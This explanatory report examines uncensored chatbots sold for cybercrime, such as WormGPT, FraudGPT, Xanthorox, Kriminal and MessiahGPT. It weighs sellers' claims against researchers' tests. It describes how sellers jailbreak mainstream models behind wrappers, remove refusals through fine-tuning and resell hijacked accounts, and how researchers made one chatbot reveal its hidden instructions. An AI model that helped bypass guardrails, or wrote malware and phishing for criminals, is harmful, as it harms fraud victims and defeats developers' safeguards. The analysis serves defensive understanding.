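# Generative AI for malware, phishing and hacking tools: what uncensored chatbots claim and what they deliver

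## What is an uncensored chatbot sold for cybercrime?

An uncensored chatbot is one whose seller claims it will answer any request, including criminal ones. Since 2023, such products have appeared on hacking forums, on the messaging app Telegram and on the open web, mostly as subscriptions. Sellers promise help with phishing, which means using messages or fake web pages to trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. They also promise malware, which is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer. Examples include password stealers and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The first famous brand, WormGPT, lasted about six weeks in the summer of 2023, but similar products were still being sold years later. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) described one called Luciferus, which was selling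 by subscription on a hacking forum in September 2026.

### Where the refusals come from

Every one of these products runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on an enormous quantity of text and produces text, including computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of that training. In the first stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to capture the patterns in those examples. At this point the model will continue a fraudulent invoice as readily as an honest one. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they rate highly. Developers use this stage to train the model to decline harmful requests. A company that turns the model into a product may then add filters that check what users type and what the model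 produces, and block what looks dangerous. The trained refusals and the filters together are the model's guardrails.

Mainstream models, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, are those that well-known AI companies offer to the public. They have guardrails, but users can sometimes get past them. A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to answer a request that its guardrails should block. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

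A seller who wants a chatbot without refusals has two cheap ways to get one. The first is to start from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. The developer's filters and monitoring run on its own computers, so they don't cover downloaded copies, which nobody can recall. Further training can also undo the refusals built into the model.

The second way is to resell a mainstream model. The seller passes customers' requests to the model, uses a jailbreak to get round its guardrails, and sells the answers under a new name. Such a service is a wrapper, and the model that produces the answers is its backend model. A recent example is Kriminal, a subscription chatbot on the open web. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers at ThreatDown found it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. The South Korean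 security company AhnLab, in *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools*, sorted the commercial tools on criminal markets into the same two groups.

Building a model from scratch is the least likely route, though the adverts often hint at it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with a subscription at €100 a month. The borrowed model therefore roughly limits what the product can do. A wrapper can in principle use a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, but the company that owns the model can close the account. An open-weight copy avoids that risk but is somewhat weaker. At the end of 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

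Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line to make an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps itself. This matters for cybercrime because breaking into a company's network takes many steps, unlike writing a phishing email.

### The market the chatbots entered

Beginners could buy malware before anyone could ask a chatbot for it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how this came about. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and used them to break into networks. A market in tools developed later, but the tools were hard to use, so some people began selling help with setting them up. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to combine the tools and the help and charge for them as a service. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, in which criminals rent or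 buy tools, access and labour from specialists.

The division of labour was extensive. One group breaks into computers and sells the access, while another rents out networks of machines it has taken over. Hughes and colleagues describe operations in which low-paid staff with almost no technical skill run the tools, and they note that most cybercrime now relies on ready-made material circulating online. The security company Sophos reported in *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* that sellers on Exploit, a prominent Russian-language forum, offered malware, leaked data, stolen login details and access to hacked organisations.

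Several of these goods do the jobs that chatbot sellers now advertise. A phishing kit is a ready-made package for running fake login pages. A crypter disguises malware so that security software does not recognise it. Sellers often call the result "fully undetectable", or FUD, meaning that no antivirus product flags it at the time of sale. Other sellers trade in exploits. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that an attacker could use.

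"No skill needed" was thus an old sales line by 2023, and partly true. A chatbot that writes a fake login page competes with kits that already contain one, which other criminals have tested and which may come with customer support. Unlike a kit, the chatbot can answer unanticipated questions or rewrite its output for a new target. Showing that a chatbot can do the job does not show how useful those extra abilities are to a criminal.

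Hughes and colleagues add that the criminal underground rarely invents technology because it lacks the research money and skills. It is good at adapting mature, legitimate products and finding ways to charge for them, and WormGPT closely fits this pattern.

### The original WormGPT

A user calling himself "Last" first mentioned WormGPT in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, saying it was in development. He began selling it on 28 June as an alternative to ChatGPT for "blackhat" (criminal) work, and by mid-July he was also advertising it on Exploit. Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, a study of AI in the criminal underground for the security company Trend Micro, lists prices of €100 a month, €550 a year, or €5,000 for a private installation. Last said WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model that anyone could download. He insisted that it was a customised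 system rather than a jailbreak of ChatGPT, and Sancho and Ciancaglini thought he was probably right.

In July, the security firm SlashNext asked WormGPT to write an email for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money. SlashNext's Daniel Kelley called the result "unsettling" and the email remarkably persuasive. WormGPT quickly became famous, and much of the press coverage was alarmed, but the business was small, with roughly 200 paying customers according to the seller.

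That figure comes from an interview with the journalist Brian Krebs, who published his investigation on 8 August on his site, Krebs on Security (2023). Krebs traced the seller's older forum nicknames to social media accounts in the name of Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Porto, Portugal. Morais spoke to him willingly and said that he had done only about a third of the work on WormGPT himself, with other programmers doing the rest. The company Outpost24, which pieced together a timeline in *Dark AI tools*, likewise concluded that Last was mainly the seller and that someone else, who may have bought the project in July, was the developer.

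Krebs also went through the seller's forum history. From August 2022 Last had sold a program that stole data and recorded keystrokes, and he had also sold a modified version of another password stealer. Well before he had a chatbot, he knew how to get and sell malware. The AI was a new product line for him, so his case is weak evidence of whether AI can turn a novice into a malware author.

Morais told Krebs on Security that WormGPT now blocked subjects including ransomware, financial crime, drug trafficking and murder. He said he was also working to block business email compromise, for which the service still produced output, though it was usually incomplete. He wanted customers to see the product as "uncensored" and no longer as "blackhat". These statements are hard to reconcile with what Last told a forum member as recently as late July, that malware from WormGPT would almost certainly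 be fully undetectable by most antivirus products.

Sales of WormGPT ended within a day or so of Krebs's article. Sancho and Ciancaglini date the end of sales to 8 August, and Outpost24 dates the announcement to 9 August. The sellers blamed media attention, though Outpost24 pointed out that the decision followed the publication of a real name. Some customers had apparently paid for a year or for life. One complained that his licence had stopped working, and users on two forums called WormGPT a scam. In their farewell message, the sellers admitted that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone with a well-known jailbreak could get results as good or better.

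Other sellers released rivals that same summer, including FraudGPT, and later sellers reused the WormGPT name. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* covers two "WormGPT" services that appeared on another forum in October 2024 and February 2025. The security company Cato Networks traced both to existing commercial models. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* quotes Vitaly Simonovich, the researcher who traced them, describing WormGPT as "a recognizable brand" for uncensored models in general. In September 2025 another seller began advertising what its Telegram channel called WormGPT 4. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it on sale at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access.

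AhnLab has since reported the leak of a WormGPT user database with the emails, payment information and subscription records of more than 19,000 people. That is far more than the 200 or so customers of 2023 and suggests real demand, but it doesn't show what the customers got for their money.

### Uplift, and four tests for an advert

Uplift is what a criminal can do with a tool beyond what the same person could do with the next best alternative, so measuring it requires specifying that alternative. Governments and AI companies reason about new models in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "marginal risk" as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

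In an invented example, 30 of 100 beginners set up a working phishing page with ready-made kits, and 33 of another 100, equally able, do so with an uncensored chatbot. The seller could truthfully advertise that 33% of complete beginners succeed with the product. But the uplift is only 3 in 100, because about 30 of them would have succeeded with a kit.

If a third hundred use a mainstream chatbot and 33 of them also succeed, AI has still added 3 successes per hundred over the kits. But the criminal brand has added nothing, because its buyers could have had the same result without it. Much of the confusion about these products comes from crediting a brand with what AI in general can do.

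A real trial of this size, with a hundred people in each group, could not detect a difference between 30 and 33 percent, because the margin of error on that gap is about 13 points either way. Success rates also leave out uplift in time or volume. Someone who would have succeeded anyway may finish in an hour instead of a day, or send the same fraud in six languages. Uplift also varies from person to person. An experienced malware seller like Last has better alternatives than a teenager on his first forum, though he may also be better at spotting when the chatbot's code is wrong.

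For any task that a seller advertises, there are four things to check:

1. Does the service exist? Someone has to pay and receive a chatbot that answers.
2. Does its output work? The code has to run, and the email has to fool somebody other than the person who ordered it.
3. Does it beat the substitutes? These include kits, mainstream models, free open-weight models and hired help.
4. Does it show up in real harm? Investigators have to find it in an actual attack, with an actual victim.

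A chatbot can pass one test and still fail another. Criminals may well use one in real attacks when a kit would have served them equally well, in which case it passes the fourth test but fails the third. The fourth test is also the hardest to judge, because a phishing email seldom contains evidence of what wrote it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that a recorded rise in attacks could come from AI or from better detection.

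The original WormGPT has a mixed record on these tests. It did exist. SlashNext used it, and in July 2023 a customer carelessly posted a connection that, Outpost24 found, let anyone chat with it for free. It wrote at least one email that impressed a security researcher, though no one seems to have tried that email on a potential victim. The best evidence on the third test comes from the seller, who told Krebs on Security that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". Sophos looked for evidence of real harm after WormGPT closed, but could report only that the extent of its part in any real attack was unknown.

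## What tasks do sellers say these chatbots can do?

Most later advertisements follow the list of tasks in the advertisement for FraudGPT, a chatbot that went on sale on 22 July 2023, nine days after SlashNext's report made WormGPT famous. The seller offered it on Telegram and on dark web marketplaces, which people can reach only with special software such as the Tor browser. The security company Netenrich was the first to report it. The Hacker News' *New AI Tool 'FraudGPT' Emerges, Tailored for Sophisticated Attacks* gives the prices as $200 a month, $1,000 for six months or $1,700 for a year.

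In the short forum version of the advert, which Datanami printed, the seller said FraudGPT could write malicious code, undetectable malware, phishing pages, hacking tools and scam letters. The list, which ended with "sky is the limit", also included finding leaked data, vulnerabilities and "cardable" sites, meaning shops where a thief can use stolen card details.

Researchers at Cisco Talos found a much longer list on FraudGPT's dark web site, but many of the additional features have little to do with a language model. The subscription supposedly included hosting for ten web pages a month, a virtual machine and a service for checking stolen card numbers. A bot for capturing one-time passcodes cost extra. Criminal markets commonly sell these services, so a customer who made money with the package would have struggled to tell how much of that money came from using the AI.

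The advertised FraudGPT package may never have existed. Talos negotiated at length with the seller and received a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" of the login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and several other would-be buyers said the seller had cheated them too. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a June survey of the market, nevertheless calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy. Rapid7 does not describe a purchase, and it says the product has become a basic wrapper, so the name may now refer to other people's services.

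Sellers have continued to advertise features like those claimed for FraudGPT, whether or not it worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) sorted adverts on English- and Russian-language forums by capability, and most of the headings would fit FraudGPT: malware, phishing, research, code and technical support, and vulnerabilities. The main addition was fake images and video. Adverts for almost every notable tool mentioned phishing. Talos noticed that the criminal feature lists also resemble ordinary chatbot use, which is mostly programming, writing and research.

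### Malicious code and undetectable malware

Sellers promise code more often than anything except phishing. The original WormGPT seller's forum posts included pictures of the chatbot writing malware in the programming language Python, and LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* reproduces some of these pictures. Among later products, Talos found offers to write ransomware, wipers (which destroy data) and remote-access tools (which let an intruder control a computer from elsewhere).

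MessiahGPT has the longest list of advertised tasks of 2026. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), a survey of underground offers published in August, reports that the chatbot's seller promises ransomware, password stealers, crypters and rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a computer. DarkGPT, which Trellix found in Russian-language Telegram channels, is advertised more vaguely as a source of malicious code and custom hacking scripts.

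Other sellers advertise that their chatbots don't refuse requests, but don't name specific tasks. Unit 42 quotes the WormGPT 4 website as advertising "an AI without boundaries". According to Markovic, the Luciferus advert offers a system that answers "without moral or ethical restrictions".

The seller of Xanthorox, which became widely known in April 2025, offers a version called Agentex that is supposed to turn a plain description of ransomware into a finished program. The chatbots of 2023 produced text that the customer still had to turn into something that ran. For *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the ordinary chatbot but could not test Agentex, which they knew only from a demonstration video.

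"Undetectable malware" was near the top of the FraudGPT list, and WormGPT's seller made a similar claim. This is an odd guarantee for a chatbot seller to make, because it covers code that customers haven't yet requested and may use months later, whereas someone selling finished malware can test it against antivirus products on the day of sale. The promise is less prominent in later chatbot adverts. MessiahGPT's seller offers to write crypters, but the boldest claim of this kind in Trellix's survey comes from the seller of a separate product, the Metamorphic Crypter.

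### Phishing pages, scam messages and company fraud

FraudGPT's seller promised a fake web page, somewhere to host it and a message to lure victims to it. A demonstration video showed the chatbot producing a page that imitated Bank of America's and a text message with a link. Netenrich thought the emails in the promotional material would be especially useful for business email compromise, the type of fraud SlashNext had used to test WormGPT.

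Later sellers repeated these promises and added a few. MessiahGPT's advert lists whole phishing kits and scripts for social engineering (manipulating people into doing what the attacker wants). Kriminal's most expensive plan includes an AI persona for "social engineering · persona craft · identity construction". Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes adverts for voice bots that make fraudulent phone calls and for artificial personas for use in romance fraud. Sellers and some reviewers claim that the voice bots can copy a person's tone and rhythm.

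Xanthorox is the exception because it officially bans criminal use. Its terms of service say that its freedom "does not extend to illicit activities", and its creator warns that anyone who uses it to make phishing sites or clone banks will lose their account. Sancho and colleagues therefore did not test these uses, though they say Xanthorox is capable of them. The creator also offers to make ransomware to order, so it is hard to take the ban at face value.

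### Leaks, vulnerabilities and exploits

The FraudGPT advert listed "find leaks and vulnerabilities" on a single line, but these are two different jobs. Finding a leak means searching for stolen data that is already circulating, while discovering a new vulnerability can be very hard. According to the longer FraudGPT list, customers on the "PRO" plan could check websites against a large database of known flaws, which sounds easier than discovering new ones. Conventional scanning programs do the same without AI.

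Kriminal has the most detailed price list for search tasks. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that it charges between $0.55 and $0.90 for a dossier compiled from public information and $0.12 to trace a cryptocurrency payment. Xanthorox's creator claimed that it could run live searches through more than 50 search engines. MessiahGPT is advertised as helping users exploit data breaches.

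Claims about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities are usually vaguer. The seller of APEX AI says it has a "malicious" attitude to bugs and finds both the common types and "rare exotic ones". KawaiiGPT, which anyone can download for free, has the slogan "Where Cuteness Meets Cyber Offense". Unit 42 found that its creator had posted an example on Telegram in which a user tells the chatbot to scan and exploit a wireless access point.

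Several sellers, including those of DarkGPT and Kriminal, also say their chatbots can write exploits. Kriminal's "code mode" is also supposed to reverse-engineer other people's programs. Researchers at Accenture and Google Cloud saw a July 2026 advert for MessiahGPT that offered exploits as well as writing and modifying malware, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Only APEX AI's seller seems to have published a sample. It exploits a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program. Researchers had discovered the flaw in July 2025, and both state-backed hackers and criminals had used it, so the sample isn't evidence that APEX AI can find anything new. The seller also released the exploit as a finished program without its source code, which makes it hard to check whether an AI wrote it.

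### Planning whole attacks

In 2023, sellers' claims about these tasks were mostly promises. FraudGPT's seller told SlashNext about two coming products, DarkBART and DarkBERT, which would supposedly help attack critical infrastructure and provide information on vulnerabilities unknown to software makers. DarkBERT was a real model, but a South Korean security company had built it to fight cybercrime and had not released it publicly. SlashNext could not tell whether the seller had access to it.

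APEX AI's advert on DarkForums, a criminal forum, is much more concrete. It says the buyer enters a target's web domain and the service gathers public and leaked information about the target, ranks the ways in and returns a plan that ends with ransomware, including the commands for each step. The seller's sample listed exposed login details, a known flaw in the target's remote-access software and a recently appointed security chief who might fall for a phishing email. Trellix could not verify that the tool does this reliably. The thread attracted interested buyers within a day.

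A second advert, on the Exploit forum, offers what Trellix thinks is the successor to the same product for $100 a month. The seller says the company made APEX AI "to work for you, not instead of you". According to the seller, it handles small scripts easily, but serious work takes skill with AI, and anyone who expects a finished masterpiece from a single request should look elsewhere. The seller calls it "a tool, not a wizard". Sellers of criminal software have little reason to understate what it does, so this is probably the most believable claim in any of the adverts. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a user can type in a domain and receive a complete attack.

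Rapid7 found that criminals were using AI for routine work such as drafting lures, fixing code and sorting stolen data. The expected move to fully autonomous hacking systems was not happening.

### Card fraud and hacking lessons

Several tasks on the longer FraudGPT list involved payment cards. The seller claimed the chatbot could find shops that were easy to defraud, identify cards that skip an extra security check and test stolen card numbers. A language model has no special access to any of this. The testing relied on an outside checking service named in the advert.

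Sellers of later chatbots say less about cards. MessiahGPT's seller offers guides to fraud and carding, the criminal term for using stolen card details. APEX AI's seller names carders among its intended customers but promises only to sort and search large amounts of data, which is a more modest and more plausible claim.

FraudGPT's seller also said it would teach customers "to code/hack". This should matter most to beginners, yet few later sellers feature it. Some offer a community instead. DarkGPT's seller advertises round-the-clock assistance and membership of a hacking community, and KawaiiGPT's users swap tips in a Telegram channel that had 180 members in November 2025. Google's survey found some adverts, though, for technical support that would help customers expand their skills.

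### The products side by side

The table lists sellers' main claims and how far anyone outside the business has checked them. A check may be only one request that the chatbot answered.

| Product | First reported | Advertised price | Main tasks claimed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (original) | 2023 | €100 a month | Malware, fraud emails | SlashNext obtained a persuasive email |
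| FraudGPT | 2023 | $200 a month | Malware, phishing, card fraud, vulnerabilities, lessons | Cisco Talos tried to buy it and never got in |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | $300 a month | Malware, finished programs, web research | Sancho and colleagues tested the chatbot, which fell short of its advert |
| KawaiiGPT | 2025 | Free | Hacking help of all kinds | Unit 42 tested it |
| WormGPT 4 | 2025 | $50 a month | Anything, without limits | Unit 42 tested it |
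| DIG AI | 2025 | Free | Anything, without refusals | Resecurity tested it |
| DarkGPT | 2026 or earlier | Three free queries, then paid | Malware, exploits, hacking scripts | None beyond confirming that it was live |
| MessiahGPT | 2026 | From $8 a month | Malware, exploits, phishing kits, carding guides | None beyond confirming that it was live |
| APEX AI | 2026 | $100 a month | Attack plans, vulnerabilities, code | Attack planning unverified |
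| Kriminal | 2026 | Free to $99 a month | Exploits, dossiers, payment tracing, false identities | ThreatDown identified the models behind it |
| Luciferus | 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum | Anything, without restrictions | Sophos got malware code but did not run it |

The lowest prices have fallen sharply since 2023, when customers paid €100 or $200 a month. By 2026, several products were free and one cost $8. Xanthorox was more expensive, at $300 a month or $2,500 a year for the advanced package. Rapid7 warns against relying much on any single figure, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing the prices. Luciferus's three plans cost $35, $55 and $75 on the forum but $22, $34.75 and $47.14 on its own website, where they had different names, and Sophos could not explain the difference.

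The sellers also compete with stolen access to mainstream models. Trellix found a bot on Exploit that buys hijacked Claude sessions for $0.50 to $35, depending on the account type and remaining allowance. Another service claims to resell access to mainstream models at 65% below the official price, with no extra filters. A criminal who can get past the mainstream models' guardrails may have little reason to pay for an uncensored chatbot.

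### How the advertisements persuade

Sellers can easily make demonstration videos as proof of what their chatbots can do. FraudGPT's video showed it producing a fake bank page on request, but LevelBlue got comparable scripts and emails from ChatGPT by rewording the requests, although ChatGPT's text messages were much tamer. Xanthorox's creator posted screen recordings on YouTube, and in one of them a user asks how to build a nuclear weapon at home. The chatbot replies that this takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The recording shows that the chatbot will answer the question, but Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* called the recording an advertising stunt because any college textbook has the same information.

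MessiahGPT's comparison table works in a similar way. It compares the product with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large and presents MessiahGPT as the only one that produces output in every category. The table covers only whether each chatbot produces output, so one that wrote broken ransomware would still get full marks. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a ranking of ability.

Free trials are more informative, because they let a customer check whether the service exists and whether it refuses requests. MessiahGPT's seller offers 50 free queries without registration, DarkGPT's offers three, and the WormGPT 4 site also has a trial. A beginner still won't learn much about the quality of the code, because judging it takes skill, which the advert says customers don't need.

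Sellers' claims about reviews and user numbers are less trustworthy. According to VPNOverview, FraudGPT's seller claimed more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews while offering the first 20 buyers a free month. The seller had previously traded on other marketplaces, so the figure may include other goods. Delilah Schwartz of the security company Cybersixgill told Datanami that there were plenty of adverts for such tools but hardly any reviews from actual users.

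Kriminal's homepage claims more than 18,400 messages and more than 2,300 active users. If both figures are right, the average user has sent about eight messages, while the cheapest paid plan allows roughly 200 a month. Red Hot Cyber reported that DIG AI's administrator boasted of about 10,000 requests in the first 24 hours. Those requests were free, and many could have come from people who were just curious.

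Price tiers make a small operation look like a software company. Kriminal has five, along with a changelog and a polished checkout page. The tiers can also hint at how long a seller expects to stay in business. WormGPT 4 costs $175 for a year and $220 for life, a difference of only $45. A seller who planned to pay for expensive computers for a decade would probably charge more for lifetime access.

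Some sales pitches now target investors rather than customers. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a site that uses the WormGPT name and seeks investment in a "next-generation unconstrained LLM". The site claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, an average of over $20,000 each. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted the figure and were looking into it.

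Other sellers say the same abilities are for research. Xanthorox's creator says it is for ethical hacking and penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a system with its owner's permission. KawaiiGPT's website calls it a "pentesting" companion, and APEX AI has one mode for penetration testing and another for planning ransomware attacks. Such claims are sometimes true, because professional testers need exploits too. Talos describes an uncensored model called WhiteRabbitNeo that its makers offer to security teams for both attack and defence. But a seller can also use the research label as an excuse if the police investigate. In March 2025 Xanthorox's creator said the work was for "educational purposes", but a few months later his online shop was selling "Evil AI".

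### Who reports the offers

Nearly everything known about these adverts comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. They have the staff to watch criminal forums, but they also profit when readers are worried. Varonis's *Xanthorox AI* (2025) goes through the product's advertised modules, finds most of the claims believable and closes by offering a demonstration of Varonis's own email protection. It accepted the claim that the product could search the live web, but Sancho and colleagues got an error message when they switched on internet access.

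Claims about these chatbots tend to get stronger as others repeat them. Trellix writes in its survey that outsiders cannot verify APEX AI's performance. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on the same survey, claims more than APEX AI's own seller does, writing that the service "provides nation-state-level attack planning capabilities" and that an early-stage hacker can carry out an attack with a single prompt.

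Repetition can also make one source look like several. Resecurity's *DIG AI* (2025) says that criminal use of the chatbot rose in the last quarter of 2025 and accelerated during the winter holidays, but gives no user counts. Paganini (2025), in *DIG AI*, repeated the claim on 18 December, a week before Christmas. Resecurity also cites a rise of more than 200% in "mentions and use" of malicious AI tools on criminal forums. That figure combines mentions with use, and a forum user can mention FraudGPT to complain about it.

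A commercial motive doesn't make a finding wrong. Talos sells security too, but it reported that FraudGPT was a scam. Sancho and colleagues recommend a filtering product from their employer, Trend Micro, in the same article that calls Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming". Vendors can reliably report that an advert existed, what the product cost and what happened when they tried it, but their claims about what criminals can now do are much less reliable when inferred from an advert. For instance, ThreatDown takes the tagline of one Kriminal persona, "financial intelligence · money flows · asset tracing", to mean money laundering as well as asset tracing, although the tagline does not mention laundering.

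Sellers also use publicity to market their tools. Daniel Kelley of SlashNext, who had helped make WormGPT famous, also wrote the first report on Xanthorox. SiliconANGLE's *Xanthorox AI emerges as a new malicious threat in cybercrime communities* (2025) covered the report the day it came out. Xanthorox's creator at first seemed frightened by the attention and called the system a proof of concept, but he was soon bragging about the coverage and selling access for $200 a month, later $300. In his new online shop, he cited Kelley's post as though it were an endorsement. Scientific American found that he had sold at least 13 subscriptions by then.

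## Which AI models run behind the brand names?

Several sellers claim to have built their own criminal models. Xanthorox's creator advertised custom models running on his own servers. Kriminal's seller told a cybercrime network that the product was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", and MessiahGPT's seller claims to have trained a model from scratch. So far, every model that outsiders have identified behind one of these brands has belonged to someone else.

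A customer could in principle be paying for a new model the seller trained from scratch, an open-weight model the seller downloaded and altered, a wrapper around a mainstream model, or a product that doesn't exist. The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A customer finds out quickly if there is no product, but the other three look the same on the screen.

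### Wrappers around mainstream models

Wrappers are the most common type. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found that jailbroken access to commercial models still dominated the market, although sellers no longer launched new brands every week. Hughes and colleagues cite a study, carried out in 2023, of 212 services that ran on only eight backends.

The evidence is most detailed for Kriminal. ThreatDown read the code that Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers and found a list of AI suppliers, each with a link to the page where the operators top up their credit. The list describes Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the main engine for all chats. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4.

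The chatbot's answer is the weaker evidence. ThreatDown itself calls such self-reports "suggestive, not evidence", because operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like. Models also misidentify themselves without being instructed to, since they can't look up their own files. The supplier list is more convincing because it seems to be for the operators' own bookkeeping, and it contradicts their sales pitch.

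Todd considers the Grok finding solid because the code and the chatbot agree. Both identify xAI as the company, but the code lists several forms of Grok 3, while the chatbot gave a different version. Either the list was out of date or the chatbot was wrong. The mismatch hardly affects the attribution, but it matters for ThreatDown's claim that Kriminal gives anyone "frontier AI" for $12.99 a month. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, so by August 2026 neither was a frontier model.

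Kriminal's code also lists Claude, for long documents, at 15 cents a message instead of 10. The code doesn't show how the operators got access to Claude, and the chatbot confirmed Grok but not Claude. In its conclusion, ThreatDown treats Claude's role as settled, while Todd calls it a single data point. Kriminal also uses Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models. Both are open-weight, so the operators could have downloaded them, but they pay someone else to run them.

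The evidence for the WormGPT that appeared in February 2025 is similar but weaker. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) reports that he accessed the chatbot on Telegram and got it to name Grok and reveal the seller's hidden instructions. A few days later, he found that the seller had changed the instructions to try to stop the chatbot from revealing them. That suggests the instructions were real, though it doesn't prove that the model was Grok. CyberScoop asked xAI for comment but had no reply before publication.

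BlackhatGPT's seller presented it as an entirely new criminal model and published videos of it writing malicious code. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (2024), the second of the Trend Micro team's reports on criminal AI, describes how researchers connected to a web address shown in one video and found only a user interface that sent requests to OpenAI. This is better evidence than a chatbot's answers about itself, because the researchers could see where the requests went. Two rivals, EscapeGPT and LoopGPT, openly sold jailbroken access to OpenAI's models.

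Sancho and colleagues sent Google evidence that the Xanthorox chatbot ran on Gemini. Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox was using its models. No outside test is as reliable as the supplier's confirmation, because only the supplier can see both the requests and the accounts behind them. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group added that Xanthorox was running on several commercial products, including Gemini.

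### Open-weight models under new names

The original WormGPT is the best-known altered open-weight model. It was based on GPT-J 6B, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. With about six billion weights, GPT-J 6B was small even for that time.

In May 2024 TrendAI still regarded WormGPT as the only criminal product that looked like a real model trained on malicious data. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) shortened this to "only one criminal LLM". WormGPT was someone else's model with some extra training, though the shortened description could suggest that its makers built it from scratch.

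The extra training apparently made little difference. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum post by people claiming to be the developers of a much-reported criminal chatbot. The researchers removed the chatbot's name, but the wording closely matches WormGPT's farewell message. The post says that anyone could get similar results with GPT-J 6B, the "same uncensored model". Hughes and colleagues date the post to the second quarter of 2024, months after WormGPT closed, so it may be a copy. Still, the admission carries some weight because sellers rarely tell customers that they could have had the product for free.

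The WormGPT of October 2024 is harder to classify. Simonovich traced it with "high confidence" to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Its hidden instructions mention Mixtral by name, and a seller would have little reason to include that name if the model were something else. The chatbot also gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design, including the number of sections it uses at a time, but these are weaker evidence than the instructions because they are public.

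Simonovich inferred from the model's behaviour that the seller had probably also fine-tuned it on criminal material, but the instructions alone could explain that behaviour. It is also unclear whether the seller was running a downloaded copy of Mixtral or paying another company for access.

### Has anyone trained a criminal model from scratch?

Trend Micro's researchers have followed this question since August 2023. By May 2024, they thought criminals had given up trying to train their own models and were jailbreaking existing ones instead. TrendAI argued that criminals want an easy life and adopt a new technology only if it pays better than what they already use. Training a model requires expensive computing and skilled labour, whereas jailbreaking was cheap and still worked.

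TrendAI also thought a "real WormGPT 2.0" was becoming more feasible as fine-tuning got cheaper and open models improved. But in January 2026 Ciancaglini and Sancho reported that they still knew of no homegrown model running on criminals' own computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly wrote the following month that criminals "struggle to develop custom models". These researchers mostly see what sellers advertise or what passes through their own company's systems. A gang that trained a model for private use might escape their notice, though it would face the same costs.

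MessiahGPT's seller claims that it is the exception, a model trained from scratch on unrestricted manuals, dark web archives, leaked documents and unfiltered internet text, according to Trellix. The seller says the model has had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to teach models to refuse requests, and therefore has no concept of harm or illegality.

Part of this is plausible, since a model that never went through safety training would have no trained refusals. But developers also use the later stages of training to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, so the seller would have needed another way to do that, such as fine-tuning on sample conversations. Large collections of internet text also contain a good deal about crime and the law, so a model trained on them would very likely have a concept of illegality, even though it might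 not refuse requests.

Cost is a bigger problem. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a seller trains a fairly modest model, which uses 10 billion weights at a time, on 10 trillion tokens. That would take about 600 billion trillion calculations. If a high-end AI chip manages 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a thousand of them would need about 17 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the bill would be roughly $830,000.

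MessiahGPT's paid plans start at $8 a month, so it would need about 8,700 customers on the cheapest plan for a full year to cover that one training run. That excludes the cost of staff, failed attempts and the computers that answer customers' questions. A successful criminal business could perhaps afford it, but would end up with a middling model when better ones were free to download. A model to rival the leading ones would cost hundreds of times more.

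The seller would also need 10 trillion tokens of data. Manuals, leaks and dark web archives could supply only a small fraction of that, so nearly all of it would have to come from the ordinary internet. AI companies filter internet text partly to remove spam and duplicates, which make a model worse, yet the advert presents the lack of filtering as an advantage.

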